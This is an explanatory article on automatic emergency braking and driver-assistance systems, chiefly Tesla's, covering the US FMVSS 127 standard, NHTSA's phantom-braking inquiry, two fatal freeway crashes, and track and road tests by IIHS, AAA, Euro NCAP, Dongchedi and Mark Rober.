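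In February 2020, after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA's consumer rating programme test collision avoidance against common roadside obstacles. It named traffic safety hardware (including barriers and crash cushions) and vehicles seen from the side. NHTSA revised the programme in 2024 and added pedestrian braking, lane keeping and blind-spot features. It did not add barriers or crossing vehicles to the programme or to the binding standard it issued the same year.

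### What the US standard requires

That standard is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, or FMVSS 127. It requires a car to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, but only if that vehicle is ahead in the same lane and facing the same way, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The car must also begin to brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, it must brake for a vehicle but may still hit it.

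The tests are less demanding than the headline figure suggests. Up to 50 mph, the car has to stop for a stationary vehicle with no help from the driver. In the fastest runs, the tester also presses the brake, but too lightly to avoid a crash, and the car has to supply the rest of the braking. The pedestrian tests go up to only about 40 mph. Adult dummies cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, sometimes at night, and a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars.

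A car could therefore pass every test and still drive under a trailer, because the test vehicles all face away from the car. The tests also don't include a fire engine parked at an angle. The standard covers the most common hazards, and NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, but it doesn't directly address any of the four crashes in the table.

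The standard has two false activation tests. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. The plate returns a strong radar echo. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars. It must not automatically brake harder than a quarter of a g in either test. These are sensible checks for radar-based systems and for driving on narrow streets. They do not include shadows, bridges or oncoming trucks, so a camera-only car prone to braking for those could still pass.

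The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the standard. According to the Federal Register, NHTSA clarified how warnings should look and sound, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and denied the other requests. The group's president, John Bozzella, called the result "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety.

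The complaint about frustrated drivers has a physical basis. To stop from 50 mph without contact, a car must start braking at least 1.3 seconds before impact, even on dry asphalt with perfect brakes, but a driver can still steer clear until about 0.9 seconds before. The standard therefore requires cars to brake while some attentive drivers are still planning to go around. Most of those drivers will steer sooner than that, and a sharp turn of the wheel overrides the braking in a Tesla. But forbidding any contact at 50 mph pushes designers toward earlier and less certain braking decisions, and Bozzella was right that drivers will notice some of them.

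In January 2025 the Alliance took NHTSA to a federal appeals court. The court put the case on hold the next month at the new administration's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026, as Harris and colleagues reported. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to give large carmakers two more years, moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open to comment for 60 days after its publication, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the change. The announcement's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as already made.

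NHTSA justified the extension by citing early tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". This supports the carmakers' claim that the target is difficult, but not Bozzella's other claim, that meeting it would do little for safety, since crashes are most likely to kill at high speed and in the dark. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

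The dispute is now about how much emergency braking must do, rather than whether cars should have it. In March 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all light vehicles, and they have since met the last part of the pledge, which covered heavier pickups and vans, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). When they made the promise, IIHS expected such systems to reduce rear-end crashes by 40%.

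### The cost of braking too readily

Tesla owners have long complained of the opposite failure, unnecessary braking. In a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), about a third of the sudden slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, in situations such as a truck approaching in the distance. Sally Bergquist, a Model S owner in Alabama, said her car "randomly throws on the brake" when other vehicles come toward her. NHTSA does not verify such complaints, but Tesla had far more of them than any other make.

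A system that brakes for crossing trucks must also avoid braking for oncoming trucks that will pass safely. On a gently curving road, a truck in the opposite lane can seem, for a second or so, to be on a collision course. Software that ignores anything not travelling in the car's own direction will never brake for that truck or for the trailer at Williston. Once designers count more vehicles as threats, the car has to judge correctly every truck it meets on a two-lane road, and it meets a great many for each one that pulls out in front of it.

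In February 2022, NHTSA (2022) opened an inquiry, PE22-002, into unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3s and Model Ys. It had received 354 complaints and estimated that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars. In May, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla that the count had reached 758. News of the inquiry may have prompted some owners to complain, so the doubling does not show that the cars got worse.

The inquiry was mostly about driver assistance rather than emergency braking by itself. In a July 2024 letter, NHTSA (2024) described the alleged defect as Autopilot braking "with no imminent collision hazard present". It split the allegations into false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking, and excessive or unrequested braking. It also asked Tesla about 148 recorded clips already classed as false slowdowns, requesting the car's speed before and after each slowdown, the maximum and average braking,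 and how long the braking lasted.

Those were the right things to ask for, because the danger from behind depends largely on how hard and how long a car brakes. A car on a motorway that brakes at 0.3 g for one second loses about 7 mph, and a following car whose driver has not yet reacted comes 1.5 metres closer. That is unpleasant but rarely dangerous. A car that brakes at 0.9 g for two seconds from 70 mph loses 39 mph. If another car is one second behind and its driver has not begun to brake, the gap shrinks from 31 metres to about 14, and at that closing speed the cars would collide in less than 0.8 seconds.

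NHTSA closed the inquiry, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on June 29, 2026. NHTSA (2026) listed 1,182 complaints made to the agency and another 25,731 incidents from Tesla, about 22 times as many, but no crashes or injuries. The agency found that the slowdowns neither moved the cars sideways in their lanes nor closed the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022 to reduce the problem. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

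Some of that fall may come from owners who had got used to the slowdowns or had already complained once, but it is too steep for that to be the whole explanation, and the software probably accounts for much of it. The more useful result is that some 26,000 reported incidents led to no known collision, so the typical false slowdown in these cars was mild. That weakens the argument that any widening of the duty to brake would cause rear-end crashes. The argument still has some force, because cruise control produced most of these slowdowns by easing off, while emergency braking for a crossing truck would have to be hard.

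A clear case of false emergency braking occurred in October 2021. Tesla sent a new test version of Full Self-Driving, 10.3, to a limited group of owners, and within a day some reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla found that two chips in the car's computer had failed to communicate properly, which led the software to misjudge the speed of other vehicles. It stopped the rollout, turned off collision warning and emergency braking in the affected cars, and issued corrected software within days. Tesla recalled 11,704 vehicles and knew of no crashes or injuries.

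Tesla's first remedy was to turn off emergency braking in those cars for a short time. It judged them safer without the feature than with braking that might activate at random on a motorway. That was a reasonable choice for a badly broken version, and it shows that false activations can cancel out the benefit of the whole feature.

### Two cars that stopped on freeways

On August 31, 2026, the news site Electrek linked two fatal crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both crashes, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind.

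The first crash happened at about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, 2025, on Interstate 4 in Florida. A semi-trailer truck tried to avoid the stopped Tesla but clipped it and overturned, and the Tesla went into the side of a second truck. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why he had stopped there. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, found a filing that appeared to match the crash. In it, Tesla marked its driver assistance "Verified Engaged" and gave the car's speed as zero.

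The second crash happened 25 days later on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. A Ford F-350 pickup hit the full width of the Tesla's rear, and the Tesla's driver died at the scene. The weather was clear and Tesla reported nothing unusual about the road, according to Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) notes that in both reports Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version and the entry on whether the road was within the system's approved area, which leaves the cause unknown. By Lambert's count, Tesla does the same in 99.9% of its crash reports, so the redactions don't suggest that it was hiding anything unusual about these two.

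The car may have braked falsely, or it may have done what Tesla designed it to do when a driver stops responding. According to NHTSA in PE16-007, if the driver ignored a series of warnings, Autopilot gradually slowed the car while keeping it in its lane. A driver who fell asleep or became ill late at night would therefore also leave a Tesla stationary with assistance engaged and no obstacle ahead. The car could also have broken down, or the driver could have slowed or stopped for a reason nobody recorded. The reporting rule adds uncertainty because it covers any crash in which assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact.

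Each explanation would require a different fix. If the cars braked for nothing, the threshold or the software was at fault. If the drivers were unresponsive, the braking worked but the cars stopped in the wrong place, which is a reason to have them pull onto the shoulder. According to Lambert, Tesla holds the recorded data that could show which explanation is correct. NHTSA's closed inquiry does not help settle this, because it covered 2021 and 2022 models.

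Whatever the cause, the crashes show that stopping can be much more dangerous than slowing down. By the gap calculation, a driver following a car that brakes by mistake for two seconds has some chance of avoiding a collision. But a truck doing 65 mph closes on a car stopped in the dark at the full 65 mph, and the Tesla was stationary when the truck and the pickup approached it.

### What would settle how wide the duty should be

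The dispute over obstacles is mostly about numbers that nobody outside the carmakers has. For any type of obstacle, a wider duty to brake is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm from the extra false stops. Let D be the deaths per mile from hitting that kind of obstacle, p the share of them that braking would prevent, and q the chance that one false stop kills somebody. The two sides balance when the number of false stops per mile is

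D × p / q

Suppose, using invented figures, that crossing trailers cause one death per billion miles, braking would prevent half of those deaths, and one false hard stop in 100,000 is fatal. Wider braking would then save lives on balance if it caused fewer than one extra false stop per 20,000 miles. Many drivers cover that distance in under two years, and most would be furious at an emergency stop for nothing every other year. Some would turn the system off. Drivers may therefore tolerate fewer false stops than safety alone would allow, so the carmakers' warning about frustration deserves to be taken seriously even if each false stop is unlikely to hurt anyone.

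Crash investigators could estimate D from police records. Testers could measure p with the kind of test the NTSB asked for in 2020, driving cars at a dummy trailer seen from the side, a barrier and a fire engine parked at an angle. They should run each test with assistance off and again with it on, because the software has a planned path for the car when it is steering. The false-stop rate is harder to measure because it takes millions of miles of driving to observe. Carmakers can measure it safely by running the wider braking rule in the background on customers' cars, recording when it would have braked, and checking the video to see whether anything was there.

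If those records showed very few false stops for slow trucks crossing the lane and large parked vehicles, there would be little reason to exempt these obstacles. False stops might be more common for fast cars approaching a junction, since it is hard to predict whether they will stop, and it would make sense for a standard to treat them separately. Braking for barriers might be required only while the car is steering itself. NHTSA has now requested figures on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking in its proposal to delay FMVSS 127, which gives carmakers an opportunity to publish them.

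## Track tests of emergency braking alone and with the assistance switched on

In 2018, engineers at IIHS, the insurer-funded research group, drove five cars toward a stationary dummy vehicle at 31 mph, first with cruise control off and emergency braking on, then with cruise control engaged. The cars were a BMW 5 Series, a Mercedes E-Class, a Volvo S90, a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2018 Model 3. IIHS had already given the emergency braking in all five its top rating, "superior".

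With emergency braking alone, the BMW, the Mercedes and the Volvo stopped in time, but both Teslas hit the target. IIHS (2018) reported that none of the five hit it with cruise control engaged. The engineers repeated the cruise control runs at close, middle and far following-distance settings, which did not change how the cars braked.

According to Electrek, Tesla replied that its emergency braking had still slowed the cars to soften the crash, as designed. This matches what Tesla promises in its manual. IIHS gave no impact speeds, so it is hard to say how much the braking softened the crash. But at 31 mph the crash was physically avoidable, because full braking can prevent contact if it starts at least about 0.8 seconds before impact. A driver can no longer swerve clear once impact is about 0.9 seconds away, so a system that waits until then has almost no time left to start braking and prevent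 contact. The other three makers were evidently willing to brake slightly earlier than Tesla was.

The Teslas' sensors were the same in both sets of runs, so the cars could detect the target, but their software set a higher threshold for emergency braking than for slowing under cruise control. With cruise control on, the Teslas started braking earlier than the BMW and the Mercedes, and all four slowed at a gentle 0.2 to 0.3 g. Stopping from 31 mph at that rate takes 33 to 49 metres, so they must have started braking at least 2.4 seconds from the target. The Volvo waited until 1.1 seconds before impact and then braked at 1.1 g, much as it had with emergency braking alone. The Volvo and the Teslas did equally well at avoiding the target with cruise control on, so a table of hits and misses would hide this difference in braking.

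### From the track to the road

IIHS also tested a cut-out like the one in the Culver City crash. The stationary target came into view about 4.3 seconds before impact, and all five cars stopped. At Culver City, an older Model S had three or four seconds and sped up instead. It hit a fire engine parked at an angle, whereas the IIHS target was an inflatable car, and this may matter more than the difference in time. AAA wrote in a later report that the assistance systems it had tested before 2022 struggled with cut-outs and with a disabled vehicle partly in the road.

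On public roads, IIHS engineers saw every car except the Model 3 fail at least once to respond to a stopped vehicle. The Mercedes had stopped for a stationary target every time on the track. Jessica Jermakian, a senior research engineer, was driving it on the road at about 55 mph with assistance on when it briefly detected a pickup stopped at a traffic light. The car then lost track of the pickup and kept going until she braked.

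The Model 3 had the opposite fault of slowing unexpectedly, which it did 12 times in 180 miles, or about once every 15 miles. Seven of those slowdowns coincided with tree shadows, and the rest were for oncoming vehicles in another lane or vehicles crossing far ahead. Jermakian judged them too mild and short to be unsafe. IIHS singled out the Model 3 for this unnecessary braking, but it was also the only car that never missed a stopped vehicle on the road. A low threshold for slowing down would produce both results, though better perception may explain part of its good record with stopped cars.

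### Steering on curves and hills

IIHS tested lane centring on three open-road curves, with radii of about 400 to 600 metres, and on three hills. Hills are hard for these systems because the lane lines disappear beyond the crest. The engineers planned six runs at each site and discarded a few. The table shows the runs in which the car stayed in its lane without touching a line or switching off its steering assistance.

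| Car | Curves | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| BMW 5 Series | 3 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| Mercedes E-Class | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Tesla Model S | 17 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Volvo S90 | 9 of 17 | 9 of 16 |

The Model 3 was clearly the best of the five. The Model S was nearly as good on curves, but it swerved left and right over the hilltops while trying to center itself in the lane, and it crossed a line in 12 of 18 runs. It rarely warned the driver to take over. The BMW more often switched off its steering assistance, doing so in 9 of 16 runs on curves.

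Steering errors matter to the dispute because they can send a car into a barrier it would otherwise have passed, as at Mountain View. David Aylor, who managed active safety testing at IIHS, had driven many miles in a Model S on Autopilot. In IIHS's *Reality check* (2018), he described the car losing track of lane markings and starting to drift, or even to leave the road, before he intervened. His test drives suggested that markings and seams where a highway splits could confuse Autopilot. IIHS engineers had seen similar problems in other makers' systems. None of the runs on curves and hills included a split.

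### Pedestrians, with emergency braking alone

AAA tested emergency braking against pedestrian dummies in 2019, using a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry and a Tesla Model 3. In the easiest test, an adult dummy crossed the road in daylight in front of a car doing 20 mph. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 40% of runs and slowed before hitting it in another 35%, but by an average of only 4.4 mph. At 30 mph, three of the four cars failed to reduce their impact speed by even 5 mph on the first run.

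Geometry helps explain why 10 mph makes so much difference. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second would meet the middle of the car's bumper. They step in front of the car's nearer edge about 0.65 seconds before impact. Full braking from 20 mph needs to start about 0.5 seconds before impact, so the car can still just stop if it brakes once the pedestrian is directly in front of it. From 30 mph, braking needs to start about 0.76 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian is still off to one side and could stop walking. The car therefore has to brake on a prediction that they will step into its path. The extra speed also makes a collision more dangerous. AAA puts a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death at 18% in a 20 mph impact and 47% at 30 mph.

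The other scenarios went worse:

- A child dummy ran out from between parked cars, and cars doing 20 mph hit it in 89% of runs.
- Two adult dummies stood at the roadside with their backs to traffic, and cars doing 20 mph hit them in 80% of runs.
- An adult crossed the road that the car was turning right into. Every car hit the dummy, without slowing at all.
- An adult crossed at night in front of a car doing 25 mph, and none of the four cars reacted.

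These percentages combine results from four cars, so they don't show how the Model 3 or any other single model performed. A 40% success rate could mean that every car stopped two times in five, or that one or two nearly always stopped while the others nearly always failed. The results at night and after a right turn were the same for all four cars, so they do apply to the Tesla.

AAA has since repeated the night test with cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years. Its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) explains that it copied the 2019 procedure so that the results would be comparable. At 25 mph on a test track, the newer cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, up from zero in 2019. They still hit it in the other 40%, and more than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark.

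### Cars and cyclists, with the assistance on

AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022) tested a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Subaru Forester and a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with steering assistance and cruise control both engaged, which on the Tesla meant Autopilot. The drivers kept their feet off both pedals and touched the wheel only as much as the system required. Each car made five runs in each scenario.

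| Scenario | Car's speed | Target's speed | Hyundai hits | Subaru hits | Tesla hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | 55 mph | 20 mph | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cyclist ahead in the lane | 45 mph | 15 mph | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cyclist crossing | 25 mph | 9 mph | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Oncoming car over the centre line | 25 mph | 15 mph | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

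Cruise control handled the slow car in all 15 runs, and no emergency braking alert appeared. The Tesla began braking 87 metres away, more than six seconds before it would have hit the target, and slowed at an average of 0.15 g.

When approaching the cyclist dummy from behind, the Hyundai twice detected it late and needed emergency braking. In one of those runs, the car ended up alongside the bicycle with about 8 centimetres between them, which AAA counted as a run without a collision. The Tesla left a gap of more than 12 metres every time.

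Emergency braking produced all ten successful stops for the crossing cyclist. AAA considered this natural, since cruise control has little to respond to when a cyclist appears from the side. The Hyundai began to brake 0.84 seconds before impact, at 0.81 g. The Tesla began earlier, at 1.04 seconds, but braked at only 0.56 g, and in two runs it stopped with about 10 centimetres to spare. From 25 mph, a stop at 0.56 g takes 11.3 metres, and the Tesla had started braking 11.4 metres away. If it had braked the same way from 30 mph, it would still have been doing about 11 mph when it reached the cyclist's path, and would have hit the cyclist unless the cyclist had already got clear.

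The Subaru never reacted to the crossing cyclist. After its first failure, the researchers tested its emergency braking against a stationary car, and it worked normally. The system was sound but could not handle a bicycle seen from the side, a limitation similar to the 2015 Model S's with trailers seen from that angle.

### Why every car hit the oncoming car

AAA's worst result came in the test with an oncoming car, where all 15 runs ended in a collision. The Hyundai and the Subaru did not brake at all, but the Tesla slowed from 25 mph to an average of 2.3 mph by the moment of contact. Because the target was still approaching at 15 mph, the closing speed at impact was about 17 mph instead of 40.

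The Tesla could have passed this test only by steering, because the target kept moving at 15 mph down the middle of the road and would have hit even a stopped car. The lanes were 10 feet wide and the target reached about 85 centimetres into the Tesla's lane, so it overlapped a centred Tesla by only about 25 centimetres. A driver could have moved over by that much without leaving the lane, but Autosteer, which does not steer around obstacles, kept the car centred. Critics who judge the car as a whole can fairly cite this as an example of automated steering doing worse than an awake driver would, though it isn't a failure of emergency braking.

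The Tesla displayed the oncoming car at 97 metres but did not brake for another 2.9 seconds, whereas it had braked 0.4 seconds after displaying the slow car ahead. AAA suggested that the system was uncertain how to respond. The delay may also have been deliberate, to avoid false braking for oncoming traffic. AAA kept the test speeds low to protect its equipment, and thought the cars were unlikely to provide any meaningful help at rural highway speeds.

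### How Euro NCAP arrives at a grade

In June 2025 Euro NCAP graded the Porsche Macan Very Good, with 85% for Assistance Competence and 92% for Safety Backup. It graded the Tesla Model S Moderate, with 30% for Assistance Competence and 94% for Safety Backup. The Tesla's lower grade was due entirely to its Assistance Competence score.

Assistance Competence has two halves, driver engagement and vehicle assistance. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) lists the points for each half, and for Safety Backup in the last three rows.

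| Part of the score | Points | Euro NCAP's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 10 of 25 | Name and promotional material suggest full automation; handbook is accurate |
| System status | 14.9 of 25 | Clear, but no head-up display |
| Driver monitoring | 5 of 20 | Robust check for hands on the wheel; cabin camera not in use |
| Driving collaboration | 1 of 25 | Steering resists the driver, then switches off |
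| Speed assistance | 21.1 of 25 | Slows for curves and junctions |
| Cruise control | 40 of 40 | Avoided every target without emergency braking |
| Steering | 35 of 35 | Stayed in lane through an S-bend at up to 75 mph |
| System failure | 25 of 25 | Timely warning of a blocked sensor |
| Unresponsive driver | 20 of 25 | Controlled stop in the lane |
| Collision avoidance | 49.8 of 50 | Almost full marks |

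The first four rows make up driver engagement, for which the Tesla scored 30.9 out of 100. The next three make up vehicle assistance, for which it scored 96.1. The Assistance Competence score was 30%, well below the two scores' average of about 64%. Evidently the lower one sets the overall score, so strong assistance cannot make up for weak driver engagement. Euro NCAP concluded that the Model S "fails to balance" its high level of support with similar driver engagement, which could lead drivers to rely on the system too much.

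This choice greatly affects the result. If Assistance Competence and Safety Backup counted equally, the Model S would have 62% overall and the Macan about 88%. Averaging engagement and assistance first would raise the Model S to about 79%. The higher figure is reasonable if a car should get credit for everything it does well, and the lower one is reasonable if capable assistance itself gives drivers a reason to stop paying attention.

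Tesla lost more points for its steering than for the name Autopilot, though the name gets most of the publicity. Euro NCAP deducted 24 points for the steering's resistance to the driver and 15 for consumer information, which covered the name and the marketing together. Full marks for consumer information would have raised the driver engagement score to only about 46.

Euro NCAP graded the Model S Moderate for a mismatch between capable assistance and weak driver engagement, though the grade is sometimes mistaken for a criticism of Tesla's braking. Cruise control stopped the car for stationary, slower and braking targets, for one that cut in and for one revealed when the car ahead moved away, and emergency braking never had to intervene. IIHS had found the same strength in 2018, as had AAA in 2022. Euro NCAP had also graded the Model 3 Moderate in 2020, for a similar mismatch. Five years of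 software updates did not change the grade, partly because the faults Euro NCAP found were in how Tesla treats the driver.

The Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS were all rated Moderate, near the bottom of the 2025 group. Euro NCAP criticised the EX30 for letting drivers keep using the assistance after repeated hands-off warnings, whereas the Model S locks them out.

### Thirty-six cars on a closed Chinese highway

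In July 2025 the Chinese car site Dongchedi, owned by TikTok's parent ByteDance, ran a much less orderly test with the state broadcaster CCTV. They closed a highway and drove 36 models through staged hazards with driver assistance switched on and other cars moving around them. The hazards included a stationary truck in an unlit construction zone, sudden cut-ins and a dummy wild boar that charged across the road, InsideEVs reported. They also ran a plain test of emergency braking, which most of the cars passed.

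A Model 3 and a Model X each passed five of the six highway scenarios, and no other car passed more than 80%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). Models from several Chinese brands with strong reputations for driver assistance, including NIO, XPeng and Li Auto, passed only three. The Denza Z9GT and the Aito M9 each failed three, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). Xiaomi's SU7 Ultra passed one.

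Critics objected that Dongchedi had not controlled the variables well enough, and some alleged that people had interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors, according to iChongqing. Dongchedi replied that the results showed only how the cars performed in those scenarios, not their overall ability. Musk reposted the video and said Tesla had achieved "the top results" without local training data, but Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president in China, said rankings were not the focus.

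The complaint about uncontrolled variables is fair. On a track, a robot moves the target along the same path at the same speed in every run. In Dongchedi's test, other cars were driving nearby, so one model may have faced a slightly easier cut-in than another. Dongchedi also didn't score every car on all six scenarios. A results table on the fan site TeslaMagz shows that many were scored on only four or five, including 10 of the 13 cars that failed every scenario they were scored on. The Xiaomi passed one of its four.

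The two Teslas' results suggest that chance played a part. Visor reported that the Model 3 failed only the wild boar test, while the Model X avoided the boar but failed at the lane closure. The cars may differ in hardware or software, but it is just as plausible that either could have passed or failed both tests if they were repeated. A car with an even chance in each scenario would pass at least five out of six about 11% of the time, so one car in a field this size might do it by luck. Two such cars from the same maker would both do it about 1% of the time, so Tesla's lead over the field was probably real for these hazards. The order of the cars with two or three passes means very little.

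Dongchedi followed up with a test in city traffic that included pedestrians and two-wheelers. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that the Teslas again did well but had some problems.

These tests are useful mainly because they include hazards that the official programmes leave out, such as the unlit truck. Dongchedi's method is too loose to measure how good a system is, but it can expose failures that nobody was looking for. A car that drives into a parked truck in a construction zone has a problem, even if the test was poorly controlled.

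### American ratings in 2026

In May 2026 NHTSA announced that the 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass the four tests the agency had added to its consumer rating programme in 2024. Those tests cover pedestrian braking, lane keeping and two blind-spot features. The car also passed the four older tests, which include collision warning and emergency braking for a vehicle ahead, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The result applies only to cars built on or after November 12, 2025.

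The Model Y's being first to pass reflects the timing of the tests more than the quality of rival cars. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* explained that most carmakers had not yet submitted cars, and that NHTSA had postponed the new tests by a year, to the 2027 model year, after the carmakers' trade group asked for more time. The tests are pass or fail and do not count towards a car's star rating. They assess the features that work without Autopilot, so the announcement is evidence about Tesla's emergency braking but not about how Autopilot or FSD (Supervised) performs.

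IIHS provides a better comparison because it rates many makers on the same scale. In September 2026 it gave the 2026–27 Model Y its top mark, "good", for avoiding both vehicles and pedestrians. *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the BMW 3 Series as "marginal" and the BMW i4 as "poor" at avoiding vehicles. In the 2018 trial, the BMW stopped where the Teslas did not. These are different models in a tougher test, but the 2018 trial is now old evidence for the claim that Tesla's emergency braking lags behind.

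In Europe, regulators have been deciding about FSD with little public test evidence. Tesla already had approval in seven EU countries when Auto Bild's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?* reported on the pending EU-wide decision. *La France dit oui au FSD* (Bouchaala, 2026) reported that France, six weeks after judging the system not safe enough, planned to evaluate two cars itself before a vote then due on October 6. Euro NCAP does not appear to have graded FSD. Its Model S result can't be used to grade FSD because it concerns Autopilot on highways and roads between towns, while FSD also has to handle junctions, parked vehicles and pedestrians in cities.

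### What standard targets leave untested

Testers need targets that they can hit repeatedly and that every sensor will recognise. The makers of AAA's soft hatchback calibrated it to look like a small car to both cameras and radar. AAA's dummy cyclist has turning wheels so that its radar echo resembles a real bicycle's. Failing to stop for such a target is strong evidence of a weakness, because the target is designed to be easy to recognise. Passing is weaker evidence that a car would stop for a trailer seen from the side, a crushed barrier or a fire engine at an angle, and none of the IIHS, AAA or Euro NCAP runs described here used one of those.

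In its 2025 study, AAA also dressed the adult dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear. The cars avoided it 95% of the time by day, but at night the results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) similarly concluded that clothing meant to make road workers visible to drivers may keep cars from detecting them. The institute's president, David Harkey, called the problem "untenable".

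Test conditions are favourable in other ways. Before AAA's 2022 tests, dealers realigned the wheels and recalibrated the assistance systems, and the researchers cleaned the cameras and radar every day. The road was straight, flat and dry. The test drivers kept their feet off the accelerator, so the runs did not test how a Tesla responds when the driver is pressing it, as McGee was.

Small numbers of runs limit what a perfect score can prove. If a car fails a fraction f of the time, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

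(1 − f)ⁿ

A car has less than a 5% chance of passing all five runs only if it fails more than 45% of the time. Five passes out of five can therefore rule out a car that fails half the time, but not one that fails a third of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, at the same 5% threshold.

Braking distances can be more informative than pass counts, but some testers publish only passes and failures. In AAA's five runs behind the slow car, the Tesla started braking between 85 and 88 metres away. With such consistent braking and that much room, a sixth run is unlikely to fail. In its five passes behind the cyclist, the Hyundai started braking anywhere from 21 to 84 metres away, and braking slightly later could have led to a collision.

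### How far the results carry over to newer software

The Model 3 and Model S in the 2018 trial were two model years apart, yet one stayed in its lane in 17 of 18 runs over hills and the other in 5. Results from one generation of Tesla therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next. The Teslas tested in 2018, 2019 and 2022 were built when the company still fitted radar and used it for driving, and Tesla has since moved to cameras alone. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S* (2025) notes that Tesla can change the system remotely, so even a recent grade describes the car only as it was when tested.

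Updates usually improve a system, but one can also suddenly make it worse, as did the 2021 FSD version that made Tesla switch off emergency braking. A passed test can therefore become outdated just as a failed one can. Findings are most likely to hold when different testers have repeated them on different generations of car. For example, IIHS, AAA and Euro NCAP all observed over seven years that Tesla's cruise control stops early and gently for a car-shaped target. The 2018 emergency braking result has not held in the same way. Either finding may not apply to FSD, which plans its own route around obstacles and which these testers have not put through the same runs.

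## Staged demonstrations with a painted wall and child dummies

On March 15, 2025, Mark Rober released a video in which his Tesla Model Y, on Autopilot, broke through a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reported that the video had more than 20 million views by the following Wednesday. The wall was the last of six tests and the least like anything drivers encounter. The other five, all with a child-sized dummy, bear more directly on the dispute over emergency braking.

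In *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, Rober (2025) compared his Model Y with a prototype built on a Lexus RX and equipped with a Luminar lidar. The Lexus ran on adaptive cruise control, according to de la Torre's *For Some Reason, People Are Trying to Crash Teslas Into Walls*.

### Six tests of a Tesla and a Lexus

Rober first drove the Tesla at 40 mph towards a dummy standing in the middle of the road, with emergency braking on and Autopilot off, and the car hit it. When he repeated the run with Autopilot on, the car stopped in time, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Goes Up Against A Road Runner-Style Painted Wall*. He kept Autopilot on for the remaining tests and also drove at the wall at about 40 mph. Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion* lists all six tests and reports that the lidar car passed them all.

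| Test | Tesla's system | Tesla Model Y | Lexus with lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy standing in the road | Emergency braking alone | Hit it | – |
| Dummy standing in the road | Autopilot | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy running into the road | Autopilot | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dummy in fog | Autopilot | Hit it | Stopped |
| Dummy behind heavy falling water | Autopilot | Hit it | Stopped |
| Dummy with bright lights facing the car | Autopilot | Stopped | Stopped |
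| Painted wall | Autopilot | Drove through it | Stopped |

The two runs at the standing dummy are the most useful part of the film because they used the same car, cameras and dummy. The car avoided the dummy on Autopilot, so the cameras could evidently detect it, and emergency braking failed because it acted too late or not at all. IIHS had found the same difference in 2018 with a dummy car at 31 mph. At 40 mph, a system that waits until the driver can no longer swerve will start braking slightly too late to stop. Viewers who saw only one of the runs would draw opposite conclusions about whether a Tesla runs over children in plain view, depending on which run they saw.

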